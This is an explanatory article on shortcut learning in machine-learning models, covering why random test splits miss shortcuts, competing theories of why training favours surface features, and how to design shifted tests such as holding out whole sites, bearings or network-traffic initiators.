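# Shortcut learning and test sets that differ from training in site, form, duration and severity

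## What shortcut learning is and why an ordinary test misses it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model learns a decision rule that works on data like its training data but fails when conditions change. The rule relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. Researchers have found shortcuts in image recognition, medical diagnosis, language processing and industrial monitoring, often after a model with excellent test scores performed badly in a new setting.

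An engineer might build a detector for damaged bearings by recording vibration from a handful of factory machines, cutting the recordings into short clips, and training a model to label each clip healthy or faulty. Every machine has its own hum, which comes from its mounting, its wear and small irregularities in its parts. If each machine in the collection is either healthy throughout or faulty throughout, the model can label every clip correctly by recognising the machine's hum, without learning anything about the damage. A random tenth of the clips set aside as a test will come from the same machines, so the model will score close to perfect. But it will be unreliable on a machine outside the collection, because it hasn't learned that machine's hum.

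Something very similar happens with real bearings. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, trained a neural network on vibration recordings from Paderborn University, then changed only the test set. They measured AUROC, which is how reliably a model ranks recordings with a fault above recordings without it, where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. The network scored 98.6% on repeat recordings of bearings from the training data and 54% on unfamiliar bearings. Of the three ways they presented the signal, this one did worst on unfamiliar bearings, but even the best scored only 77% on them, compared with nearly 100% on familiar ones.

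The idea is much older than machine learning. Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out answers with a hoof. Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the number on a card, and reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped it correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew it and 8% of the time when nobody present did. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right total. An ordinary exhibition could not have revealed this, because the questioner knew the answer and was in plain view of the horse.

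The machine's hum and the questioner's head movement are surface signatures, the superficial features that shortcuts rely on. The intended rule is the one the designers want the model to learn, and it holds across all the conditions they care about. Whether a feature is superficial therefore depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a model that is meant to tell landbirds from waterbirds but relies on the background of the photograph. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the right feature to use.

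### A classification of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by how far they generalize. Their toy problem is telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small, fully connected network learned the task and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position. Shape would also have separated the training pictures, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

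The experiment uses two kinds of test. A same-distribution test takes its cases at random from the same source as the training cases, usually by shuffling a dataset and holding part of it back. (The literature calls this an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed".) A shifted test has cases that differ from the training cases in a known and chosen way. With these two tests and the training data, the classification looks like this:

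| Kind of rule | Training data | Same-distribution test | Shifted test | Example with stars and moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Overfitting rule | Passes | Fails | Fails | Recall each training picture and its label |
| Shortcut | Passes | Passes | Fails | Go by position |
| Intended rule | Passes | Passes | Passes | Go by shape |

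When several rules would pass the test, a model's design partly determines which one it learns. A convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over an image. Training also tends to favour whichever rule is easiest to learn.

### Memorisation is a different failure

A model memorises when it answers by recalling particular training examples or near copies of them. A model that only memorises has no basis for answering on a new picture, so a same-distribution test exposes it, as long as the test contains no near copies of training examples. A shortcut does generalise to new examples. The position rule gives the right answer on any number of new star pictures, as long as they are made the same way as the training pictures.

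The bearing detector is close to the border between memorisation and shortcut learning. Vieira and colleagues describe a model as memorising the identity of each bearing, which is fair given that the Paderborn collection has 17 bearings. This looks like recall if we count bearings, but if we count recordings it looks like a rule, and it still counts as a shortcut because that rule works on new recordings of the same bearings.

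A model can also rely on a shortcut and memorise the exceptions to it. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified mathematical version of telling cows from camels. Nine in ten training examples pair the animal with its usual background (cows on grass, camels on sand), and the rest reverse the pairing. Each example also has its own random detail. The trained model uses the background to classify the majority and the random details to memorise the exceptions, so it gets every training example right. The memorised details don't help with new examples. For a linear model in the limit of plentiful data, the paper proves that the model classifies new examples by their background.

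Such a model would score 100% in training, about 90% on a same-distribution test, and about 50% on a test where background and animal are unrelated. The drop from 100% to 90% looks like mild overfitting and gives no reason to expect the drop to 50%.

### Why a random split cannot tell the rules apart

Shuffling a dataset before splitting it distributes surface features in the same proportions across the training and test cases, so any feature that correlated with the right answer in training still correlates with it in the test.

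A little arithmetic shows how much this hides. Let f be the intended rule, h the shortcut, and P the source of both the training and the test cases. A test case on which f and h give the same answer adds the same amount to both scores. So their expected accuracies can differ by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(h)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ h(x))

If both rules give the same answer on every recording in the source, the right-hand side is zero, and the two rules get identical scores on every test set drawn from it. If they disagree on 1% of recordings, the scores differ by at most one percentage point. A larger test set makes each score more precise but doesn't change this bound.

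Cross-validation, which splits the data many times and averages the scores, doesn't help either. In *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, Keevers (2019) gives the example of a farm where all the fertilised plots are in the sun and all the unfertilised plots are in the shade. One model gives sunlight a fixed effect on the crop and another gives it none, yet both predict the yields well. To choose between them, we would have to plant a sunny plot without fertiliser or a shady one with it.

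D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed equally well on test data from the training distribution, but their results diverged on tests designed to probe particular behaviours.

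A same-distribution test can even rank a shortcut above the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, so a model that uses the ink can beat one that uses only the lesion. That advantage disappears when the model is used before a doctor has marked the skin.

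Testers can sometimes expose a shortcut without new data, because a random split often contains some exceptions to it that can be scored separately. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Bayat and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained model averaged 95.6% but scored 47.2% on its worst group, where a group is a combination of the label and another attribute of the picture. This method requires somebody to suspect the right attribute beforehand. It also fails if the surface signature always accompanies the right answer in the source, because there are then no exceptions to score.

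### Shifted tests and leakage

Otherwise the test needs cases from outside the training source for which the competing rules give different answers. The usual summary is the generalisation gap, which is the score on a same-distribution test minus the score on a shifted test. The gap was about 44 points for the Paderborn network on the raw signal.

A shifted test exposes only the rules that depend on whatever the designer changed. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising the size of the stars and moons would defeat a model that counts white pixels, but a model that goes by position would still pass. The choice of shift therefore determines what the test measures. Keevers illustrates this with school grades. Holding out individual students estimates how well a model predicts new students at schools it already covers, while holding out whole schools estimates how well it does at new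 schools.

Geirhos and colleagues say a good shifted test should have a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Requiring an intended solution excludes cases such as training on photographs and testing on white noise. Requiring difficulty seems to be more about where to spend effort than whether the test is valid, since a shifted test that every model passes still rules out some shortcuts.

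Leakage can spoil either kind of test. It is information shared between training and test data that will be missing when the model is used. It can come from near-duplicate cases on both sides of a split, or from preprocessing. For example, rescaling the data using averages over the whole dataset puts information about the test cases into the training set. Unlike a shortcut, which is a property of the model, leakage is a property of the data and how they were split. The two often occur together, because when training and test cases share a machine or patient, the model can learn surface features of that machine or patient and use them to score better on the test. Vieira and colleagues cite a count of at least 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 scientific fields.

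### Four axes of difference

An axis is a property by which a designer can separate test cases from training cases. The four axes of site, functional form, duration and severity cover many existing designs. They are a convenient way to organise work from several fields, but no standard prescribes them. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, divides faults differently. One of its two axes is whether a fault acts mainly on a single series or on the relations among several.

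The four are easiest to see in a signal that something has disturbed. Write x(t) for the clean reading at time t and x'(t) for the disturbed one. Then

x'(t) = x(t) + s·g(t) at site k, for t0 ≤ t < t0 + d

and the signal stays as it was everywhere else. Here k is the site, g the functional form, d the duration and s the severity, while t0 marks the onset. If g(t) = 1, the sensor reads too high by a constant amount s. If g(t) = (t − t0)/d, the error climbs in a straight line from zero towards s. If g(t) is a fresh random draw at every step, the disturbance is noise.

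Published benchmarks use similar notation. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), on sensor failures, disturbs one channel at a time. It scales severity so that a constant offset at s = 1 reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for calling a reading abnormal. *Tureis* (2026), on smart-home sensors, specifies each fault's onset and duration.

Suppose a detector trains on constant offsets of one standard deviation, each lasting ten seconds, on sensors 1 to 8. Each of the following changes at test time removes a different candidate for the surface signature. Putting the same offsets on sensor 9 changes only the site, and removes any quirk of the first eight sensors. A slow drift on sensor 3 changes the form, and removes the sharp step at the onset. A ten-minute offset changes the duration, and removes the ten-second gap between the two jumps. An offset of a tenth of a standard deviation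 changes the severity, and removes the large size.

Changing one axis can also change another. For example, a drift that grows at a fixed rate becomes larger the longer it lasts, so a test on longer drifts also tests more severe ones unless the designer rescales g, as dividing by d does above.

Some disturbances scale the signal instead of adding to it, as in x'(t) = (1 + s·g(t))·x(t). *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) includes an attenuation fault that multiplies the reading by a factor between 0 and 1. Other disturbances erase the signal. The stuck-at fault in *Tureis* replaces every reading in the interval with one fixed value, and *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) includes gaps with no data. Severity is hard to define for faults that erase the signal, because a sensor stuck at a normal value has lost all its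 information even though its readings may stay close to typical ones. Whoever builds the test has to state a severity scale for each form of disturbance.

The axes also apply to data without a waveform. Duration can be the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) in a text or the number of steps in a solution, and a functional form can be a new combination of familiar operations.

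"Site" can mean where the data was collected, such as a hospital, a region or a particular machine. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026) describes a contest in detecting abnormal machine sounds, where conditions such as running speed, load and microphone arrangement can change between training and test. "Site" can also mean the program that produced the data. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) holds out whole programs and also checks whether a program can be identified from its measurements.

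Site can also mean the place within a system where a disturbance acts. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) injects faults into neural networks. The site of each fault is the set of layers it affects, and its severity is low, medium or high. A detector that works on faults in new layers of a network seen in training may still fail on a new network, so a result for one kind of site doesn't show how the detector will perform on the other.

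## Why training favours surface signatures

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until it makes few mistakes on the training data. This procedure doesn't distinguish superficial features from others, so the classifier will usually learn to use a surface signature that helps predict the label. Often no model could do better with the data. But neural networks also rely on shortcuts when the true feature would have been enough, and researchers disagree about why.

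### A shortcut can be the best rule for the training data

The earlier bearing detector can be reduced to two measurements. The label y is +1 for a faulty bearing and −1 for a healthy one, and the two are equally common. The true feature x₁ measures the damage, and the shortcut x₂ measures the machine's hum. Given the label, x₁ and x₂ are independent and both have mean y, but x₂ is less noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 compared with 1 for x₁.

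A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and answers "faulty" if the sum is positive. To find the best weights, we ask how much more probable the measurements are under one label than under the other. For a normally distributed feature with mean y and variance σ², the logarithm of that ratio is 2x/σ². Adding the two features gives

2x₁/1 + 2x₂/0.25 = 2x₁ + 8x₂

Only the sign matters, so we can divide by 2 and get weights of 1 and 4.

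For a faulty bearing, the score x₁ + 4x₂ has mean 1 + 4 = 5 and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. The classifier is therefore right with probability Φ(5/√5), or 98.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, it is equally accurate for healthy bearings.

Now suppose the factory rearranges its machines, so that the hum is no longer related to the damage. In half of the cases the hum still agrees with the label, and the accuracy remains 98.7%. In the other half the score for a faulty bearing has mean 1 − 4 = −3, and the accuracy is Φ(−3/√5), or 9%. The average is about 54%. If the hum always disagrees with the label, the accuracy is 9%.

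| Rule | Same-distribution test | Shortcut unrelated to label | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Shortcut alone | 97.7% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Best weights (1 and 4) | 98.7% | 54% | 9% |

Using the shortcut was optimal for the training data. No rule, linear or otherwise, can beat 98.7% on a test from the same distribution, and more data from the same source would only bring the weights closer to 1 and 4. Finding the rule that scores 84.1% everywhere requires information that the training data doesn't contain, namely that the hum may change.

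The shortcut may not be a mistake, depending on where the model will be used. If the hum agrees with the label in a share q of cases there, the combined rule's accuracy is roughly 9% + 89.7% × q, which is higher than 84.1% when q is above about 84%.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

In the bearing example, the shortcut adds information because the true feature is noisy. In many other tasks, the true feature is enough by itself. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give the example of predicting hair colour from a portrait. The hair determines the answer, so the best rule for the training data uses the hair alone. Networks trained in the standard way still pick up other features that are associated with hair colour in the training data, and they can do worse than chance when those associations change.

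One explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple rules even when complex ones would work as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. The boundary needs only one piece if all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below it, but four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the axis.

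One experiment used a dataset with 50 features, each sufficient on its own for perfect accuracy. One feature separated the classes with a single cut, and the other 49 needed four cuts each. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label and leaves the other features unchanged. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 of the others had essentially no effect.

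Experiments with images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. The networks classified the images by the digit alone. Shah and colleagues point out that such a network will be highly confident even when the complex features contradict the simple one, so high confidence doesn't show that the features agree.

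A preference for simple rules can be defended as Occam's razor, and is a popular explanation of why neural networks generalise at all, but it can also lower accuracy, even on a same-distribution test. The researchers tried a version in which the simple feature was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy on its own, while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature. Training several networks and combining their answers didn't help, nor did training on deliberately perturbed examples.

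The features in these datasets are neatly separated, unlike those in real photographs, so it is hard to say how far the results carry over. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They defined the bias rigorously and showed it in networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others.

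### Learning one feature slows down the others

Gradient starvation is a possible mechanism for this kind of preference. Networks usually train by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers a penalty called the loss. For a two-class task the usual loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−m))

where the margin m is the label (±1) times the network's output. A positive margin means a right answer, and a large one means a confident right answer.

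Each example changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this curve, 1/(1 + e^m). The slope is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.0067, or 75 times smaller, at m = 5. So if the network quickly learns a feature that brings an example's margin to 5, that example almost stops changing any of the weights, including those that would have picked up a second feature that is slower to learn.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. It studied a simplified setting in which one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea to features that differ in strength, which is roughly how much the network's output responds to a feature when the weights change by a given amount.

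Their demonstration uses points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between the crescents. The network now separated the classes using only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

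They define starvation as follows. Let s_i be the strength of feature i, and let z_j* be the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

Making feature i stronger makes the network respond less to feature j, although feature j is as informative as before. They prove this for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in a simplified theory of very wide networks. The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise large outputs instead of the usual large weights. In the theory this removes the coupling, and in the crescent experiment it restored the curved boundary.

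Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that gradient starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature predicts as well on the test set as in training, starving the weaker features prevents some overfitting.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) divides a feature's "strength" into two properties. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The researchers built datasets in which they could set the two separately. They amplified a feature to make it more available, or passed it through layers of random nonlinear transformations to make it less so.

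They also needed a fair baseline, because some use of a shortcut can be optimal, as in the bearing example. They measure shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it. A classifier with weights of 1 and 4 in the bearing example has no bias by this measure, but it still fails on a shifted test.

In most of the experiments, the true feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, the networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification of the shortcut, they did so even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut that matched the label 85% of the time and was 64 times as strongly amplified produced a clear bias. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough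 to create it.

The researchers then represented the two features as the colours of a circle and a square, and varied the sizes of the shapes. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable guide. This may partly explain why image classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

Size can't be the only thing that makes a feature available, however. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) altered a single pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour throughout a class. Networks trained on the altered images were close to useless on unaltered ones. A pixel is the smallest feature an image can have, so its availability presumably comes from never varying within a class, whereas cats come in many poses and colours. In Shah and colleagues' terms, it is also about as simple as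 a feature can be.

### The preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues' explanation applies even to a linear model. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 features each. One feature always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label in 90% of examples and is ten times as large. The other 298 are random noise. A linear model trained in the standard way classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on a test where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the data.

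The model relied on the shortcut even though the true feature alone would have been perfect on both. When some linear rule fits all the training examples, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the max-margin rule, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Getting a margin of 1 from the true feature takes a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1. Its squared weight is therefore 0.01 instead of 1, which is why training favours it.

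The shortcut gets a tenth of the examples wrong, and the model memorises the noise in those examples, much as in the example of the cows and camels. Adding a small multiple of one exception's noise pattern to the weights raises that example's own margin by about 298 units, because each of its 298 noise values is multiplied by itself and the squares average 1. The margin of any other example moves up or down by a typical 17 units (the square root of 298), because the products are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel. The model can therefore correct an exception with little effect on the other examples.

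Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin rule gives the shortcut more influence than the true feature if the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise features. The theorem also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, such as the one in the experiment, so shortcut learning does not need overparameterisation (more weights than examples), contrary to a common view.

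They observed that a rule based on the true feature alone can give every example the same margin, while a rule that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to ordinary examples than to exceptions. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a target. On several vision and language tasks, these losses reduced shortcut learning and matched or outperformed two-stage training methods that need more computation.

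### Where the accounts disagree

Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased and proved, with some approximations, that linear networks have no availability bias. Puli and colleagues found a severe bias in a linear model. Differences in the data probably explain the conflict. Hermann and colleagues used only two features and overlapping classes, so no linear rule is perfect and the loss has a single best solution, which doesn't depend on how large each feature is. In Puli and colleagues' data, many rules fit the training examples perfectly, and the size of the weights determines which one training selects. If this is right, linear models avoid this bias only when they can't fit all their training examples.

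Shah and colleagues argue that networks draw their boundaries too close to the data, and that a network with larger margins would have used more features. Puli and colleagues instead blame the pursuit of large margins for shortcut learning. Both can be true, because a margin depends on how the features are scaled. In Puli's data, the shortcut is the easiest way to get a large margin. In Shah's data, the largest margin would come from combining all the features, but the networks don't find that solution. Training for larger margins therefore won't prevent shortcut learning in every case.

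Pezeshki and colleagues penalise large outputs to counter gradient starvation, while Puli and colleagues do so to make margins more equal. Because the two penalties are so similar, the success of one is weak evidence for its explanation over the other.

Underspecification is harder to reconcile with the other explanations. Simplicity, starvation, availability and margins all imply a consistent preference, so a retrained network should learn the same shortcut again. Yet in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, a new random seed could be enough to change a model's behaviour. The preferences may narrow down the candidate rules, with chance determining which of the remaining ones a network learns. If so, a shifted test on one trained model is weak evidence about the training procedure, since another run might fail where the first one passed.

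Some of the disagreement may be about terminology. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Hermann and colleagues treat a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the true feature. Puli and colleagues treat it as a feature whose relation to the label changes between settings. The machine's hum in the bearing example would fit only the second definition, because it was the more predictive feature in training.

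### How a network learns a rule and its exceptions together

The memorised exceptions in Puli's experiment point to a more general puzzle about how memorising relates to generalising. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks of the kind that generalise well can also fit completely random labels. This undermined the once common view that a model with enough capacity to store arbitrary labels could not be expected to learn a rule.

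*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a case simple enough to solve mathematically. Its everyday example is English verbs, where a speaker needs the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the fact that "go" becomes "went". In the model, each training input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε its label follows a fixed linear rule, and with probability ε the label is a coin toss, which the paper calls a fact. Nothing in the training data marks which labels are facts. The learner has to predict the rule's answer on new inputs and reproduce the training label for every fact.

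A linear model can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. Strong regularisation (a large penalty on large weights) keeps it from memorising the facts. Weak regularisation lets it memorise more of them but distorts the rule it learns. In one worked case, a tenth of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 examples for each input dimension. Even an ideal learner would get the rule wrong on 20.1% of new inputs. The linear model can reach about 21%, but not with the settings that let it recall the facts well.

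More flexible models can come close to having both. The ones that Farné and colleagues analyse are kernel methods, which answer by comparing a new input with every stored one. Two unrelated inputs with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so their similarity is close to 0, while an input's similarity to itself is 1. The behaviour of the kernel K (the function that turns similarity into influence) therefore matters in only two places, and the theory reduces it to two numbers:

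μ₁² = K′(0) and μ★² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

μ₁ describes the linear part, which spreads information between unrelated inputs and so represents the rule. μ★ describes an extra response that appears only when an input is compared with itself, which lets the model store a fact without affecting its answers elsewhere. μ★² is about 0.36 times μ₁² for the kernel that corresponds to ReLU units, which are very common in neural networks, and about 0.09 times for another common type, based on the error function. In the worked case, the ReLU kernel stored the facts almost perfectly and still followed the rule well, and the other kernel did not.

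In a version of the task with real photographs, kernels fixed in advance still showed the trade-off, but deeper networks, which learn their own representations, largely did not.

The model contains no shortcuts, and its facts are meaningless by design. But mathematically, its rule need not be the one the designers intended. If most of the training data follow a shortcut, the shortcut can serve as the rule and the examples that contradict it as the facts. When a network can memorise those examples one by one, training does little to change its rule.

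### Texture and shape in recent vision models

Texture in photographs is a well-studied example of a surface signature that is easier to use than the intended signal, shape. People identify solid objects mainly by shape, but texture is usually a good clue too, and it is visible in any small patch of the picture. Texture can mislead, as with the hairless cat that Hermann and colleagues mention, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than a cat's.

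Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface texture of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, then a widely used image network. Its first answer matched the shape for only 5 of the 40, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among its possible answers. Shape influenced its answers more than texture did for artefacts, but less for animals.

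Vision models have improved greatly since then, but *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes leading networks as still dependent on local, fine-grained shortcuts, which give high accuracy on standard photographs but leave the models fragile when textures change.

In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 neural networks of many designs and training methods, as Südostschweiz reported in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to separate the cues. Some versions were black silhouettes with no interior detail. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which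 keeps the details but destroys the usual overall shape.

None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and every network did worse than the people whenever the silhouette was the only cue. This is good evidence that the preference for local detail is widespread across network designs and training methods. It is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because a silhouette also removes information that a model might legitimately use. The versions with many small copies help with this problem because they keep the detail and change only the arrangement.

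A model's preference for surface signatures depends on how it is trained. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a sequence of images modelled on how human vision develops. The resulting models relied on shape and were more robust. Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks. The tendency may be inevitable, but Lu's result suggests that the training data, and the order in which a network sees them, strongly influence which features it uses.

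## Holding out sites

To hold out sites, a designer trains a model on all the data from some hospitals, machines or other sites and tests it on all the data from the others. The score depends heavily on what the designer counts as a site, and researchers disagree about when it is the right score to report.

### The procedure

The order of the steps matters:

1. Choose the grouping unit, which is whatever will be new when the model is in use. If a factory will replace its bearings but keep its machines, the unit is the bearing. If it will buy more machines, the unit is the machine.
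2. Assign whole groups to training or test, and only then cut the recordings into windows, the short stretches that the model takes as inputs. Windows often overlap, so cutting first can put near copies on both sides.
3. Fit any normalisation on the training groups alone, and apply the same rescaling to the test groups.
4. Rotate the held-out group. Train a fresh model with each group (or handful of groups) left out, until every group has been in the test once. Choose settings such as the size of the network using only the training groups.
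5. Compute the uncertainty over groups, not over individual cases.

Treating clips from the same site as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a test result. Suppose an engineer tests a detector on ten machines, holding out each machine in turn, and it averages 80% accuracy on 1,000 clips from each. If the clips were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. But clips from the same machine tend to succeed or fail together. If accuracy varies between machines with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15/√10, or 4.7 points, and recording more clips from the same ten machines would barely reduce it. This figure is approximate, because the models from different rotations share most of their training data.

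Another way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole groups at random, with replacement, many times and recalculate the score each time. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* does this with 38 programs, where the task was to tell four kinds of fault apart. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, fell from 46.9% to 27.9% on programs not seen in training, and guessing would give 25%. The corpus contains thousands of training runs, but the 95% interval for this 19-point drop still runs from 5 to 26 points.

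Every class also has to occur at several sites. Vieira and colleagues point out that the popular Case Western Reserve University bearing dataset has only one healthy configuration, so training and test sets have to share it. They avoid this problem by predicting whether each type of fault is present separately, so recordings of one fault can serve as negative examples for another.

The procedure is the same when the sites are parts of a single object, such as the layers of a neural network. In *WaveGraphNet*, Sharma, Bharade and Fink (2026) leave whole regions of a composite plate out of training to test a model that locates damage in the plate.

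### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Bearing data have several levels, and a designer can split them at any one.

| Unit that stays whole | What training and test still share |
|---|---|
| Window | Recording, operating condition, bearing |
| Recording | Operating condition, bearing |
| Operating condition (load or speed) | Bearing |
| Physical bearing | Test rig |

Splitting by operating condition tests a model on a new load or speed, but the same bearings appear in both the training and test sets. On the Paderborn data, Vieira and colleagues found that splits by condition gave overly optimistic results, as did splits by window or repeat recording. They also checked 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight used random splits, nine used splits by condition and one gave no method. None reported splitting by bearing, and all reported scores above 94%.

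Earlier studies had found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% under stricter splits. That drop could partly reflect less varied training data, since holding out bearings leaves fewer to train on. The Paderborn comparison avoids this problem because it used the same trained model on both test sets.

They also showed, with simulated data, that leakage can reverse the ranking of two models. Each bearing had three features related to the fault and one much stronger feature that identified the bearing. The best rule that ignores identity averages the three fault features and is right 90.3% of the time. When tested on bearings seen in training, logistic regression (a linear classifier) exceeded 90.3% and looked better than a small decision tree. The tree was better on new bearings once the training data included at least four bearings, because it could use only a few features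 and so was less able to memorise identities.

Something shared between training and test data, such as a bearing, causes leakage only if it predicts the label. If a bearing starts healthy and later develops a fault, its identity doesn't reveal the label, and a model that relies on identity will get the later recordings wrong.

Internet traffic offers a wider choice of units to hold out: packets, flows (the packets exchanged in one connection) and initiators (the computers that open the connections). In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that try to identify the application behind encrypted traffic. They compared a random split of flows with a split that kept each initiator's flows together. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class and averages the scores.

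| Classifier | ISCXVPN data, random flows | ISCXVPN data, new initiators | USTC-TFC data, random flows | USTC-TFC data, new initiators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearSVC (simple linear model) | 50.2% | 18.9% | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% | 98.7% | 75.4% |

On the ISCXVPN data, YaTC's lead over the simpler linear model shrinks from 28 points to about 4 when the test traffic comes from new initiators.

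Yu and colleagues also varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was 32 to 33 points higher when all the addresses were shared than when none were. After they masked the addresses and other identifiers, the difference was only about 8 points, so the identifiers accounted for most of the effect. In another experiment, they split packets at random and varied how many they kept from each flow. The random split scored about the same as a split that kept flows whole when they used one packet per flow, but nearly 18 points higher on the ISCXVPN data when they used all the packets.

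### Overlapping windows from one recording

*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second step of the procedure can matter. The researchers took a NASA recording of bearings running until one failed, divided it into windows of 30 consecutive rows of measurements, and trained a network to classify each window by stage of deterioration. When windows started one row apart, neighbours shared 29 of their 30 rows, and a random split of these windows gave 99.9% accuracy.

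The researchers then cut the recording into 44 chunks, assigned whole chunks to training or test, and made windows only within chunks. Accuracy fell to 30% ± 15. The experiment began with four stages, for which chance is 25%. The final version had three stages, for which chance is 33%, and accuracy averaged 27%.

The ± figure is the standard deviation over five training runs on the same split, which ranged from 20% to 60%. It measures how unstable the training was but does not include the uncertainty from having only one recording.

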